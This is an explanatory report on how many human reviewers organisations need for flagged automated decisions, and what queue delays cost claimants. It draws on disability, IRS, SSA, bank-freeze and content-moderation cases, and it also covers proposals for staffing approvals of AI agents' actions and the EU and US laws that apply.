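| On hold | 0 | 0, but 900 wait | −\$550 for now | Depends on the cost of waiting |
| Automated decision becomes final | 20 | 320 | −\$190 | \$194 |

The requests and the reviewers are the same in every row. If late requests succeed, the agency loses \$60 on the average case and can avoid that loss with a \$10 review, so it should hire reviewers. If late requests fail, a review is worth far more to the public, but it costs the agency \$10 plus an average of \$540 in benefits it would otherwise have kept, so an agency that cared only about its budget would let the queue grow.

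Most agencies care about more than that, and refusals also create work. If an appeal takes as long as four reviews, 250 appeals would take as much staff time as reviewing all 1,000 requests. With 900 honest people refused, the agency could easily get that many. It would then need more reviewers than if it had met the deadline, unless its appeals also expired unread, as the Instagram user's did.

If fraudsters learn that requests are approved when the deadline passes without a review, they have a reason to send more, since each one lengthens the queue and makes the others more likely to reach the deadline. The fraud rate would then rise above the 10% in the example. Approval by default is therefore safer where applicants can't easily flood the queue, as with a doctor's request to treat a particular patient, than where anyone with a stolen identity can apply online.

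## What does waiting for a human review cost the person who waits?

How much a quicker review would help the 900 honest claimants whose requests are on hold depends on how much each day of waiting harms them. A delay can harm everyone in the queue, including people who eventually get the right decision and people who never qualified, whereas a wrong decision harms only the people who receive it.

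Someone who has no wage or benefit while they wait may fall behind on rent and borrow at high interest. A patient waiting for an insurer's decision may go without treatment. People also worry and lose hours chasing their cases. Some give up. Lost work is easier to measure than worry, and the strongest evidence on delay concerns work.

### Slow examiners and disability claims

Social Security Disability Insurance supports Americans whose health keeps them from working. Applicants who earn more than about \$1,000 a month risk losing their claims, so many stay out of work until they get a decision. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a longer wait makes applicants less likely to work afterwards.

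Examiners tend to approve the sickest applicants fastest, and those applicants are the least likely to work again, so a simple comparison of long and short waits would mislead. Autor and colleagues instead used the fact that each office assigns similar claims to its examiners more or less at random. Some examiners are much slower than others but approve about the same share of claims. Applicants who got a slow examiner therefore resembled the others except that they waited longer.

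The data covered 1,009,382 people who received a first decision in 2005. Among those approved at that stage, each extra month of waiting lowered the share in work three years later by 0.39 percentage points, from an average of 9.7%, and lowered average earnings by \$126 a year, or 8.6%. The employment estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error puts the drop between roughly 0.05 and 0.73 points.

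A further test supports the result. Benefits can't start until five months after a disability begins, so a decision that arrives within those months doesn't prolong the time out of work. Autor and colleagues found no significant effect of delay among people who received a decision in that period. Among those who received one later, each month of delay cut employment by 0.46 percentage points.

Across all applicants, including those refused, each month of waiting reduced employment by 0.31 percentage points. Claims took 13.5 months on average, counting appeals, so the wait reduced employment by an estimated 4.2 percentage points, or 19%, three years after the first decision.

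People who never received benefits also lost work while they waited. Among applicants whose final refusal came in 2005, the share earning more than the limit rose by 11 points over the next year. Among those whose final refusal came in 2006, it rose by 4.4 points over that same year, and then by 10 points after the refusal.

People, not software, decided these claims. The earnings limit also makes this kind of wait unusually harmful, since someone who keeps a job while waiting for a tax refund won't lose skills in the same way. But the study shows that delay can do lasting harm even when the decision is right.

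### The price of a day

In the example of the overloaded agency, a case that joins the queue after a month of overload waits 11.7 days. Suppose the agency holds every flagged case until a reviewer reaches it, and each day of waiting costs the person \$5 (a made-up figure), for a total of \$58.50. If the automated decision has a 15% chance of being wrong, the review prevents an expected loss of \$30 and takes \$10 of staff time. Sending the case to a reviewer therefore does \$38.50 of net harm, and it would be better to let the automated decision stand.

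Write $d$ for the cost of a day to the person and $W$ for the wait in days. Chow's rule then becomes

$$pL > k + dW, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{k + dW}{L}.$$

With an 11.7-day wait, the threshold is 34% instead of 5%.

| Wait | Cost of waiting | Net value of a review at 15% chance of error | Net value of a review at 40% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | \$5 | \$15 | \$65 |
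| 4 days | \$20 | \$0 | \$50 |
| 11.7 days | \$58.50 | −\$38.50 | \$11.50 |
| 14 days | \$70 | −\$50 | \$0 |
| 30 days | \$150 | −\$130 | −\$80 |

An agency that counts only its own costs will leave out $dW$, because it doesn't pay the claimant's overdraft fees. It will then hold cases that it should have let through.

The harm from each day of waiting also varies from person to person and over time. A taxpayer who borrows \$3,275, the average US refund in early 2026, on a credit card at 20% a year pays about \$1.80 in interest for each day the refund is late. Someone with no savings may suffer little harm in the first week but may lose their home if they are still waiting when the rent is due.

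### Late refunds

When the IRS's filters flag a return as possible identity theft, the agency holds the refund until the taxpayer proves who they are. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) counts 2.6 million returns held this way between January and mid-April 2026. By then, 887,000 taxpayers had verified their identity, and the IRS had released another 269,000 refunds after checking its own records. It had confirmed 59,000 thefts, or one for every 20 refunds released. These figures don't account for the remaining returns, which number nearly 1.4 million.

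These holds may still have done more good than harm. They stopped \$565 million in possible improper payments, or about \$489 for each refund the IRS released. If each day of waiting costs a taxpayer \$5, the money saved exceeds the cost of waiting as long as genuine taxpayers waited less than 98 days on average. If half of the unaccounted-for returns were also genuine, the break-even point falls to 61 days. Across all types of hold, about 1.1 million people received late refunds that season, after an average wait of 5.5 weeks.

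Taxpayers wait far longer if a thief has already filed in their name. The IRS rejects the genuine return, and the victim has to send a paper return with an affidavit. These cases took an average of 556 days at the end of fiscal year 2023 (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024) and 676 days the next year. The average fell to 630 days in 2025 and 600 in the first part of 2026. At \$5 a day, waiting 600 days costs \$3,000, nearly as much as the average refund.

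The IRS had more than 500,000 of these cases open in April 2026. If the backlog is stable, Little's law implies that the IRS finishes about 830 cases a day. The IRS says a case should normally take 120 days. To meet that target at the same pace, it would have to cut the backlog to about 100,000.

It isn't clear how far a shortage of reviewer hours explains the delay. The IRS moves staff from these cases to its phone lines during the filing season, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service has published conflicting figures on how much of their time this takes. The figure is 15% in its June report and 82% in an August update to its *Reduce Average Time to Resolve Identity Theft Victim Assistance Cases*, with only 16% left for the cases themselves. At 82%, the unit would lose most of its capacity for several months a year. Inefficient procedures may matter more if the correct figure is 15%.

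### Three days to check a phone call

In April 2025, the Social Security Administration (SSA) began running anti-fraud software on benefit claims made by phone. The SSA announced that claimants with suspicious activity on their accounts would have to prove their identity in person (Social Security Administration, 2025). It expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year, or 1.6%, NBC San Diego reported. But staff held claims for up to three business days to run the check, so people whom the software never flagged also had to wait.

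*DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025), which draws on internal documents, reports that the Social Security Administration (SSA) checked more than 110,000 claims and flagged less than 1% of them. Two had a high probability of fraud. *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (SSA, 2025), a memo from the head of operations to the commissioner, reports that none did. It also reports that the hold on claims had cut local offices' ability to process phone retirement claims on time by 25%, during a period of record applications.

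Holding 110,000 claims for three days each makes claimants wait a total of 330,000 days. If each day costs a claimant \$5, the total is \$1.65 million, or \$825,000 for each of the two suspicious claims. A fraudulent claim that paid \$2,000 a month would take 34 years to cost that much. The real cost was probably lower, because some claims took less than three days and some applicants didn't need the money yet. But even at 50 cents a day, the hold would have cost claimants \$82,500 per suspicious claim.

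Leland Dudek, SSA's former acting commissioner, told Nextgov/FCW that the agency had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days. His figure covers all transactions involving direct deposit, both online and by phone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hold on phone claims. The check may also have deterred some fraudsters, who wouldn't appear in a count of flagged claims.

The hold's overall effect on payment times is harder to determine. AARP, which represents older Americans, reports that the share of people paid within two weeks of applying fell from 86% to 81%. SSA blamed its backlog mainly on the number of people reaching retirement age and on a new law that extended benefits. SSA still changed the policy within weeks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025).

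### Frozen accounts

A late refund delays one payment, but a frozen bank account can cut off all of a person's money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Wells Fargo froze more than a million accounts after a faulty automated filter suspected a fraudulent deposit. Customers could not reach any of their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. That adds up to at least 14 million days without access, or \$70 million if each day is valued at \$5, which is surely too low for someone who can't buy food.

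Reuters (2017) reviewed complaints about locked accounts, including one from a customer who had moved a dying mother's savings into her current account. The bank then locked the account for almost three months, and the customer wrote that her mortgage was close to foreclosure. Reuters could not confirm the details.

CFPB (2022) found that the bank froze whole accounts when less restrictive options were available, so much of the harm was avoidable. If a customer with \$2,000 deposits a suspicious \$300 cheque, the bank can hold the \$300 and leave the rest alone. The findings don't show how much of the two weeks customers spent waiting for a reviewer.

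### Who waits longest and who gives up

People who turn out to be right often wait the longest. In the disability data, applicants approved at the first decision waited 3.6 months on average, while those who were refused and carried on waited 27.8 months, and seven in ten of them eventually won. The people refused at first had also been poorer. Six years earlier, they had earned about \$20,500 on average, compared with \$30,100 for those approved at first.

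Another 36% of the people who were refused at first dropped their claims. Some would have lost anyway. A slower first decision didn't make people more likely to drop out, but Autor and colleagues compared examiners whose speeds mostly differed by less than two months, so they can't tell whether the prospect of two years of appeals put people off.

A person who gives up can also look guilty. A taxpayer who misses the IRS's single letter about a suspicious return gets no reminder, and often can't get help by phone. In the 2026 filing season, staff answered 19% of the 2.4 million calls to the line for people who needed to verify their identity. The Taxpayer Advocate Service notes that people whose problems software can't settle are often those who most need help, such as elderly or disabled people and those without reliable internet access.

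### When a slow review beats a fast mistake

A claimant may reasonably prefer a slow decision by a person to a fast refusal by a computer. Whether she is better off waiting depends on what the software would have decided. If it would have wrongly refused her, at a cost of \$200, a review is better for her as long as it takes less than 40 days. If the review takes 11.7 days, she is \$141.50 better off than if she had been refused. If the software would have approved her claim at once, the review only delays her money. An agency with a long review queue should therefore be more willing to add refusals to the queue than approvals.

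Whether a review is worthwhile for the whole group with a 15% chance of error also depends on what waiting costs the people the software was right to refuse. If they are all thieves using stolen identities, their waiting needn't count, and a review after 11.7 days is worth 15% of \$141.50, minus \$10 for the reviewer, or about \$11. If they are like the disability applicants, who stay out of work until they get a decision, including the cost of their wait means the review does \$38.50 of net harm.

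A mistake in a fast decision also does less harm if someone can correct it quickly. An agency that refuses a claim in a day and decides appeals in a week may serve people better than one that takes a month over every first decision. Disability applicants could not get a quick review. For most of those who appealed, a slow review was better than accepting the refusal, but the wait still harmed them. If every month did the same harm, waiting 27.8 months cut their chance of working later by 8.6 percentage points.

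### Making the wait less harmful

Provisional payment removes most of the harm for people whose claims look valid. Suppose the agency immediately pays a claim that has a 15% chance of error and reviews it 11.7 days later. If the agency can recover half of any \$200 it paid by mistake, the review saves an expected \$15 for \$10 of staff time, and nobody waits. If it recovers less than a third, the review costs more than it saves. Provisional payment suits claimants whom the agency can find again, but not claims made with stolen identities. An honest person who has spent the money may also end up in debt. SSA's head of operations proposed something similar for phone claims. Staff would decide a claim first, and a specialist unit would follow up if the software later flagged it.

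A rule change can sometimes help without any early payment. Autor and colleagues suggest that letting disability applicants work while they wait may do more for long-term employment than encouraging them to return to work years later.

Reviewing hardship cases first helps when the cost of waiting varies a lot. Suppose one claimant in ten loses \$32 a day and the rest lose \$2, for an average of \$5. If the agency reviews the first group within a day, the others wait about 12.9 days instead of 11.7, and the average cost of waiting falls from \$58.50 to about \$26. The agency needs no more reviewers, but it needs a quick way to tell who is in hardship, and everyone has a reason to claim it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has asked the IRS to prioritize identity-theft victims at risk of financial harm. By August 2026, the IRS had begun to screen cases for quick closure, but the Advocate's office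 saw no sign that it had started prioritizing cases with a high impact on taxpayers, as it had promised.

Telling people where their case stands doesn't directly shorten the wait, but it lets them plan and may save them from calling. PaymentsJournal, a trade publication, reports that the regulator found banks had also failed to give customers the information they needed to get their accounts unfrozen. Better information can speed up reviews when the same staff review cases and answer the phones. In the 2023 filing season, IRS staff spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting for calls and could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time.

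Compensation can repay interest and fees, but it can't restore a lost job or home. Disability applicants who win can receive up to 17 months of back-dated benefits, without interest. When Bank of America compensated customers for freezing their unemployment benefits, it also had to cover the losses that followed, as JD Supra reports. If an agency owed every claimant \$5 a day, it would pay the \$58.50 from its own budget and so have a reason to shorten the queue. The incentive weakens if payment comes years later. Wells Fargo's freezes ran from at least 2011 to October 2016, according to *CFPB Orders Wells Fargo to Pay \$3.7 Billion*, and the regulator didn't order the bank to compensate customers until 2022.

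## How can staffing be derived from risk, and does any law require it?

Paying people for the time they wait gives an agency a reason to hire reviewers, but doesn't determine how many it should hire. U.S. Bank started with the staff it had and limited its alerts to match. An organisation can instead set the threshold from the cost of errors, forecast how many cases will score above it, measure how long a review takes, and then calculate the headcount.

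In the running example, an error costs \$200 and a review costs \$10, so the threshold is 5%, and 2,000 of the 10,000 daily cases score above it. A reviewer finishes 36 cases a day, so the agency needs 56 people to review them all, and they would be busy 99% of the time. The square-root rule adds about eight people to keep waits short, which brings the total to 64, compared with the 20 the agency has.

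The other 44 would cost \$360 a day each, or \$15,840 in total. They could review the 1,280 cases with a 15% chance of error that the agency now leaves unchecked. That would prevent 192 errors a day, worth \$38,400, so the agency would gain \$22,560 a day.

Eight of the 44 don't increase the number of reviews on a normal day. An agency that promises decisions within days could keep its queue under control with 57 people. But 57 people can handle only 3% more work than forecast, while 64 can handle 15% more, so the extra staff mostly protect against a forecast that is too low. The agency needs 64 people at work, so if staff are away one day in five for holidays, illness and training, it has to employ 80.

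The agency should measure review times when reviewers aren't rushed. If its overworked staff had cut reviews from ten minutes to seven and a half, the same calculation would give 42 people instead of 56, and the new team would have to keep rushing.

### What could reverse the result

Each row of the table changes one figure and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Figure used | Hiring all 44 stops paying if it is |
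|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | \$200 | below \$82.50 |
| Chance of error in the extra cases | 15% | below 6.2% |
| Share of the extra cases that reviewers get wrong | 0% | above 8.8% |
| Cost of a reviewer per day | \$360 | above \$873 |
| Share of the loss from errors that the agency bears | 100% | below 41% |

Smaller changes can reverse the result when combined. If an error cost \$120 and reviewers got 5% of the extra cases wrong, hiring all 44 would lose money, though neither change alone would do so. The last row shows why an agency that bears only part of the loss might refuse to hire even when the public would gain.

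If a review took 30 minutes instead of 10, it would cost \$30, and the cases with a 15% chance of error would no longer be worth checking. But the agency would still be short of staff, because reviewing the 500 cases with a 40% chance of error would take 42 people.

New reviewers also need training, which took six months for California's claims staff. If the agency's 44 recruits needed as long, the agency would spend nearly \$2 million over 125 working days before they finished a case, and would need another 88 working days to recover that money. If a surge is likely to last less than about ten months, borrowing trained people is better than hiring new ones.

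### Choosing the threshold and the staff together

The calculation above sets the threshold first and leaves out the cost of delay. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng include that cost and choose the threshold and the number of reviewers together. Their example is a platform whose software leaves up posts that score below a threshold and sends the rest to reviewers.

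They add up four costs. One is the harm from toxic posts that the software leaves up, minus the benefit of leaving harmless posts alone. The others are reviewers' pay, mistakes in how the software labels the posts it sends to reviewers, and delay. The number of reviewers follows from the threshold:

$$R = N\left(\frac{p_1 g_1}{\mu_1} + \frac{p_2 g_2}{\mu_2}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of posts that arrive in a day, of which a share $p_1$ are toxic and a share $p_2$ are harmless. The fractions of toxic and harmless posts that score above the threshold are $g_1$ and $g_2$. One reviewer can finish $\mu_1$ toxic posts or $\mu_2$ harmless posts in a day.

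Suppose, with made-up figures, that 10,000 posts arrive in a day, 500 of them toxic, and that a reviewer can finish 30 toxic posts or 60 harmless ones a day. A low threshold sends 450 toxic and 1,020 harmless posts to review, which takes 15 + 17 = 32 reviewers. A higher threshold sends 400 of each, which takes 20. At \$360 a day per reviewer, the higher threshold saves \$4,320 but misses another 50 toxic posts. If the other costs don't change, it is better only if a missed toxic post does less than about \$86 of harm.

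To find the best threshold, the platform can calculate the total cost at many thresholds and pick the one where it is lowest. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng derive a formula for the cost of delay that speeds this up by replacing a full simulation of the queue with a much simpler random process. In their simulations, the method found the best threshold and staffing in every scenario. Platforms commonly choose a threshold that catches as many toxic posts as possible while keeping false flags rare. In the simulations, measures of that kind matched the total cost only when missed posts or reviewers' pay dominated the other costs.

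If posts arrive independently of one another and their number doubles, all four costs double too. The best threshold therefore stays the same and the number of reviewers doubles, as expected when staffing follows risk.

The model sets staffing at just enough people to keep everyone busy, with none to spare. In the running example, that would mean 56 people instead of 64. It also assigns posts to reviewers at random, for fairness, and gives each reviewer a separate queue, so one reviewer can be idle while posts wait for another.

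### When hiring is slow

An agency that can't hire 44 people soon can try other measures. Pooling teams is cheap, but it reduces only the need for spare staff. If four specialist teams shared the 2,000 reviews equally, each would need 18 people, or 72 in total. Merging them would reduce the total to 64, but the reviews themselves would still require 56 people, and the agency has 20.

Faster tools can close more of the gap. If software that gathers the documents cut a review from ten minutes to six without causing more mistakes, the agency would need 34 people to keep up with its reviews, and its 20 reviewers could finish 1,200 cases a day.

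That is a one-off gain, and growth in the number of cases can use it up. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates how long it takes. If a team can handle $s$ times its current load, and the load grows by a fraction $g$ each year, the load overtakes the team after

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. A team with twice the capacity it needs is overloaded after 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year. If the growth rate is 15%, it takes five years. Naito therefore argues for limiting the growth of the load, because organisations can rarely train people that fast. At 30% growth, the agency would need 207 reviewers instead of 56 after five years. Each of the new reviewers might still prevent more loss than they cost, but the agency might not be able to find and train so many.

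Limiting intake at a benefit agency, however, would leave claimants with nowhere else to apply. A better option is reserve staff, trained reviewers who have other regular jobs. If 36 employees each spent one day in ten on reviews to stay in practice, they would do the work of 3.6 full-time reviewers in normal times. In a surge, all 36 could join the team of 20, bringing it to 56.

Random checks below the threshold don't increase capacity, but they show whether the agency needs more of it. Suppose one reviewer spends a week on 180 randomly chosen cases from just below the 15% threshold. These cases are about as risky as the ones just above it, so the checks prevent about as many errors as the reviews they replace. The reviewer would expect to find 27 errors, enough to put the true rate somewhere between about 10% and 20%. Since any case with more than a 5% chance of error deserves a review,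 a week of checks would be enough to show that the agency is short of reviewers. (U.S. Bank's tests gave it similar evidence.)

While the shortage lasts, the agency needs a written rule about who may raise the threshold. Besanson recommends that every threshold have an owner, a record of who approved it, an effective date and a history of changes, with approval from legal, compliance and engineering staff and from experts on the work. The agency could add an expiry date, so that a threshold raised in a busy month drops back after 30 days unless the owner renews the change. The owner should also record whether risk or staffing prompted the change, because the minutes at U.S. Bank left out the real reason for ending the tests.

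### Proposals for supervising AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, for example by placing orders or running code. Agents can send approval requests much faster than people can approve them. But the organisation that runs the agents can slow them down, whereas a benefit agency can't slow down its claimants. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to match agents' requests to the number of reviewers.

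In Besanson's SARC (state, action space, reward and constraints) framework, every rule that sends an action to a human operator has a time limit based on how long the action stays reversible. If no operator can handle the request in time, the software refuses the action. Besanson uses the Erlang C formula to predict the average wait. If that wait is longer than the limit, the organisation has to add operators, change the rule or block that kind of action.

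In the main example, an agent that places purchase orders needs approval for any order of €50,000 or more, and the limit is ten minutes. The simulation has two operators who take six minutes per case on average and are busy about 42% of the time. The formula gives an average wait of a little over a minute before an operator picks up a case. If the number of requests doubled, the operators would be busy 84% of the time and the average wait would be about 14 minutes.

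Comparing the average wait with the limit is too lenient, however. The ten minutes have to cover the review as well as the wait. If review times vary as the formula assumes, about a quarter of the orders sent to operators would miss the limit, even though the operators are idle more than half the day. An organisation should set its staffing by the share of requests that miss the limit.

Besanson's simulation didn't test the staffing rule, because the link between workload and waiting came from the formula rather than from data. In the simulation, the software blocked every prohibited order as long as its checks worked perfectly. About 160 of every 1,000 simulated orders went to an operator, which adds up to 16 hours of reviews.

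Refusal is a sensible default for a purchase order, because someone can place the order again later, but it would be a poor default when an agent asks to shut down a failing machine.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, recommends limiting how many reviews each person does in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If requests exceed the limit, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If the agency's reviewers became careless after their thirtieth case and it capped them at 30 a day, the number of people it needs for throughput would rise from 56 to 67.

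To find the right limit, an organisation has to know when accuracy starts to fall. Reid and colleagues suggest mixing known errors in with the real requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest reviewing past cases again with plenty of time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. They didn't test either method.

Naito would make anyone who submits an unusually large document, or too many documents, spend a set time waiting in return for the reviewers' time they use. His proposal covers AI-written patent applications, court filings and academic papers rather than agents. Software would count features such as claims, pages and references and compare each count with the usual number. The submitter would then wait at an office that checked their identity. A patent application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references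 could score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so with a base time of two hours the applicant would wait 16 hours. Naito chose waiting over a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other applicants.

Nobody has implemented this scheme, and Naito doesn't recommend the waiting requirement as it stands, because it would burden disabled people and those who live far from an office. He simulated the scheme's effects using assumed ranges for figures such as the growth in submissions. In 91% of the runs, the scheme delayed overload longer than adding reviewers alone did, and the median gain was three years. But if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the scheme did better than adding reviewers alone in fewer than half of the runs.

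The European Patent Office charges for every claim beyond the fifteenth, and Naito cites research showing that applicants filed fewer claims after it introduced such fees in 2008. An organisation could likewise charge its departments for the reviewer time their agents use. This would give departments a reason to make their agents ask for review less often, but they might do so by letting the agents take more risks.

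### What the law requires

A law can require an organisation to have reviewers without requiring enough of them. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Law | Duty to have a reviewer | Time limit | Duty to have enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people must oversee high-risk systems | None for a review | No number of staff |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A person can usually demand human intervention in a significant automated decision | One month to respond, up to three in some cases (Article 12) | None stated |
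| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints | "Timely", with no fixed limit | None stated |
| US Bank Secrecy Act and examination manual | Banks need a compliance officer and must report suspicious activity | 30 days to report, or 60 in some circumstances | Staff must be adequate for the bank's risks, but no number |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system and can disregard or reverse its output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This sets the number of reviewers for each match but doesn't set the size of the team. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves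 it free to organise its own resources.

Neither article applies yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit checks and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the law that postponed these duties kept the requirement for competent overseers.

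Besanson argues that oversight can be effective only if an operator is available when a case arrives, which would make a long queue a legal problem. Naito points out that oversight rules cover what reviewers must do but not how the number of reviewers should increase with the workload. Naito's description is closer to the wording of Article 14, though a court or regulator could still accept Besanson's argument. Even then, an organisation might be able to shorten its queue by raising the threshold for review, because Article 14 doesn't fix the share of cases that people must review.

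Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then they can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. European data protection authorities don't accept token human involvement as a way around this rule. That could indirectly limit the number of cases per reviewer, since someone with five seconds for each case can hardly do more than agree with the software.

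The Digital Services Act is clearer about appeals. Article 20 bars platforms from deciding complaints about their moderation solely by automated means. Facebook's 2020 decision to stop reviewing most appeals would probably break this rule in the EU today. The largest platforms must also publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, but the act sets no minimum number. It lists adding moderation resources as one possible way to reduce serious risks.

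American banking rules come closest to requiring staffing based on risk. The Bank Secrecy Act calls for banks to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers, which affects how they divide their staff but not how many they need. Under the manual that bank examiners use, banks should assign adequate staff given their risks and transaction volume, and should not tailor the number of alerts solely to the staff they have. The manual is guidance rather than a statute, but U.S. Bank paid heavy penalties after limiting its alerts to fit its staff.

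A legal time limit can push an organisation to hire, but it doesn't guarantee enough reviewers. For example, California missed the federal standard for unemployment decisions even before the pandemic.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should first compare the history of the threshold with monthly staffing, case volumes and any measure of how risky the cases were. The auditor should also ask for the calculation behind the headcount and check whether it was done before the hiring and starts with the harm errors could cause.

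The auditor needs to know the ages of the cases in the backlog as well as their number. A backlog of 1,800 could mean that every case waits three days, or that most move quickly while a few hundred have waited for months. The auditor should separately count cases that the system closed without a review, since they no longer appear in the backlog.

Minutes per case show whether reviewers are keeping up by rushing. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each, how often reviewers overrule the software, and how many planted errors they catch. The auditor has to interpret these together. At ten minutes per case, the agency's reviewers should overrule the software in about 32% of cases. If they sped up to seven and a half minutes without losing accuracy, the figure would drop to about 28%, because the additional cases they reached would be less risky. A drop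 to 20% would suggest that they were missing errors.

Finally, the auditor should ask for the error rate in cases just below the threshold and compare it with the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If the organisation doesn't check such cases, the auditor can have someone review a random sample, but the sample mustn't be too small. With a true error rate of 15%, a sample of 20 cases has about a 4% chance of containing no errors, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the organisation has enough reviewers.
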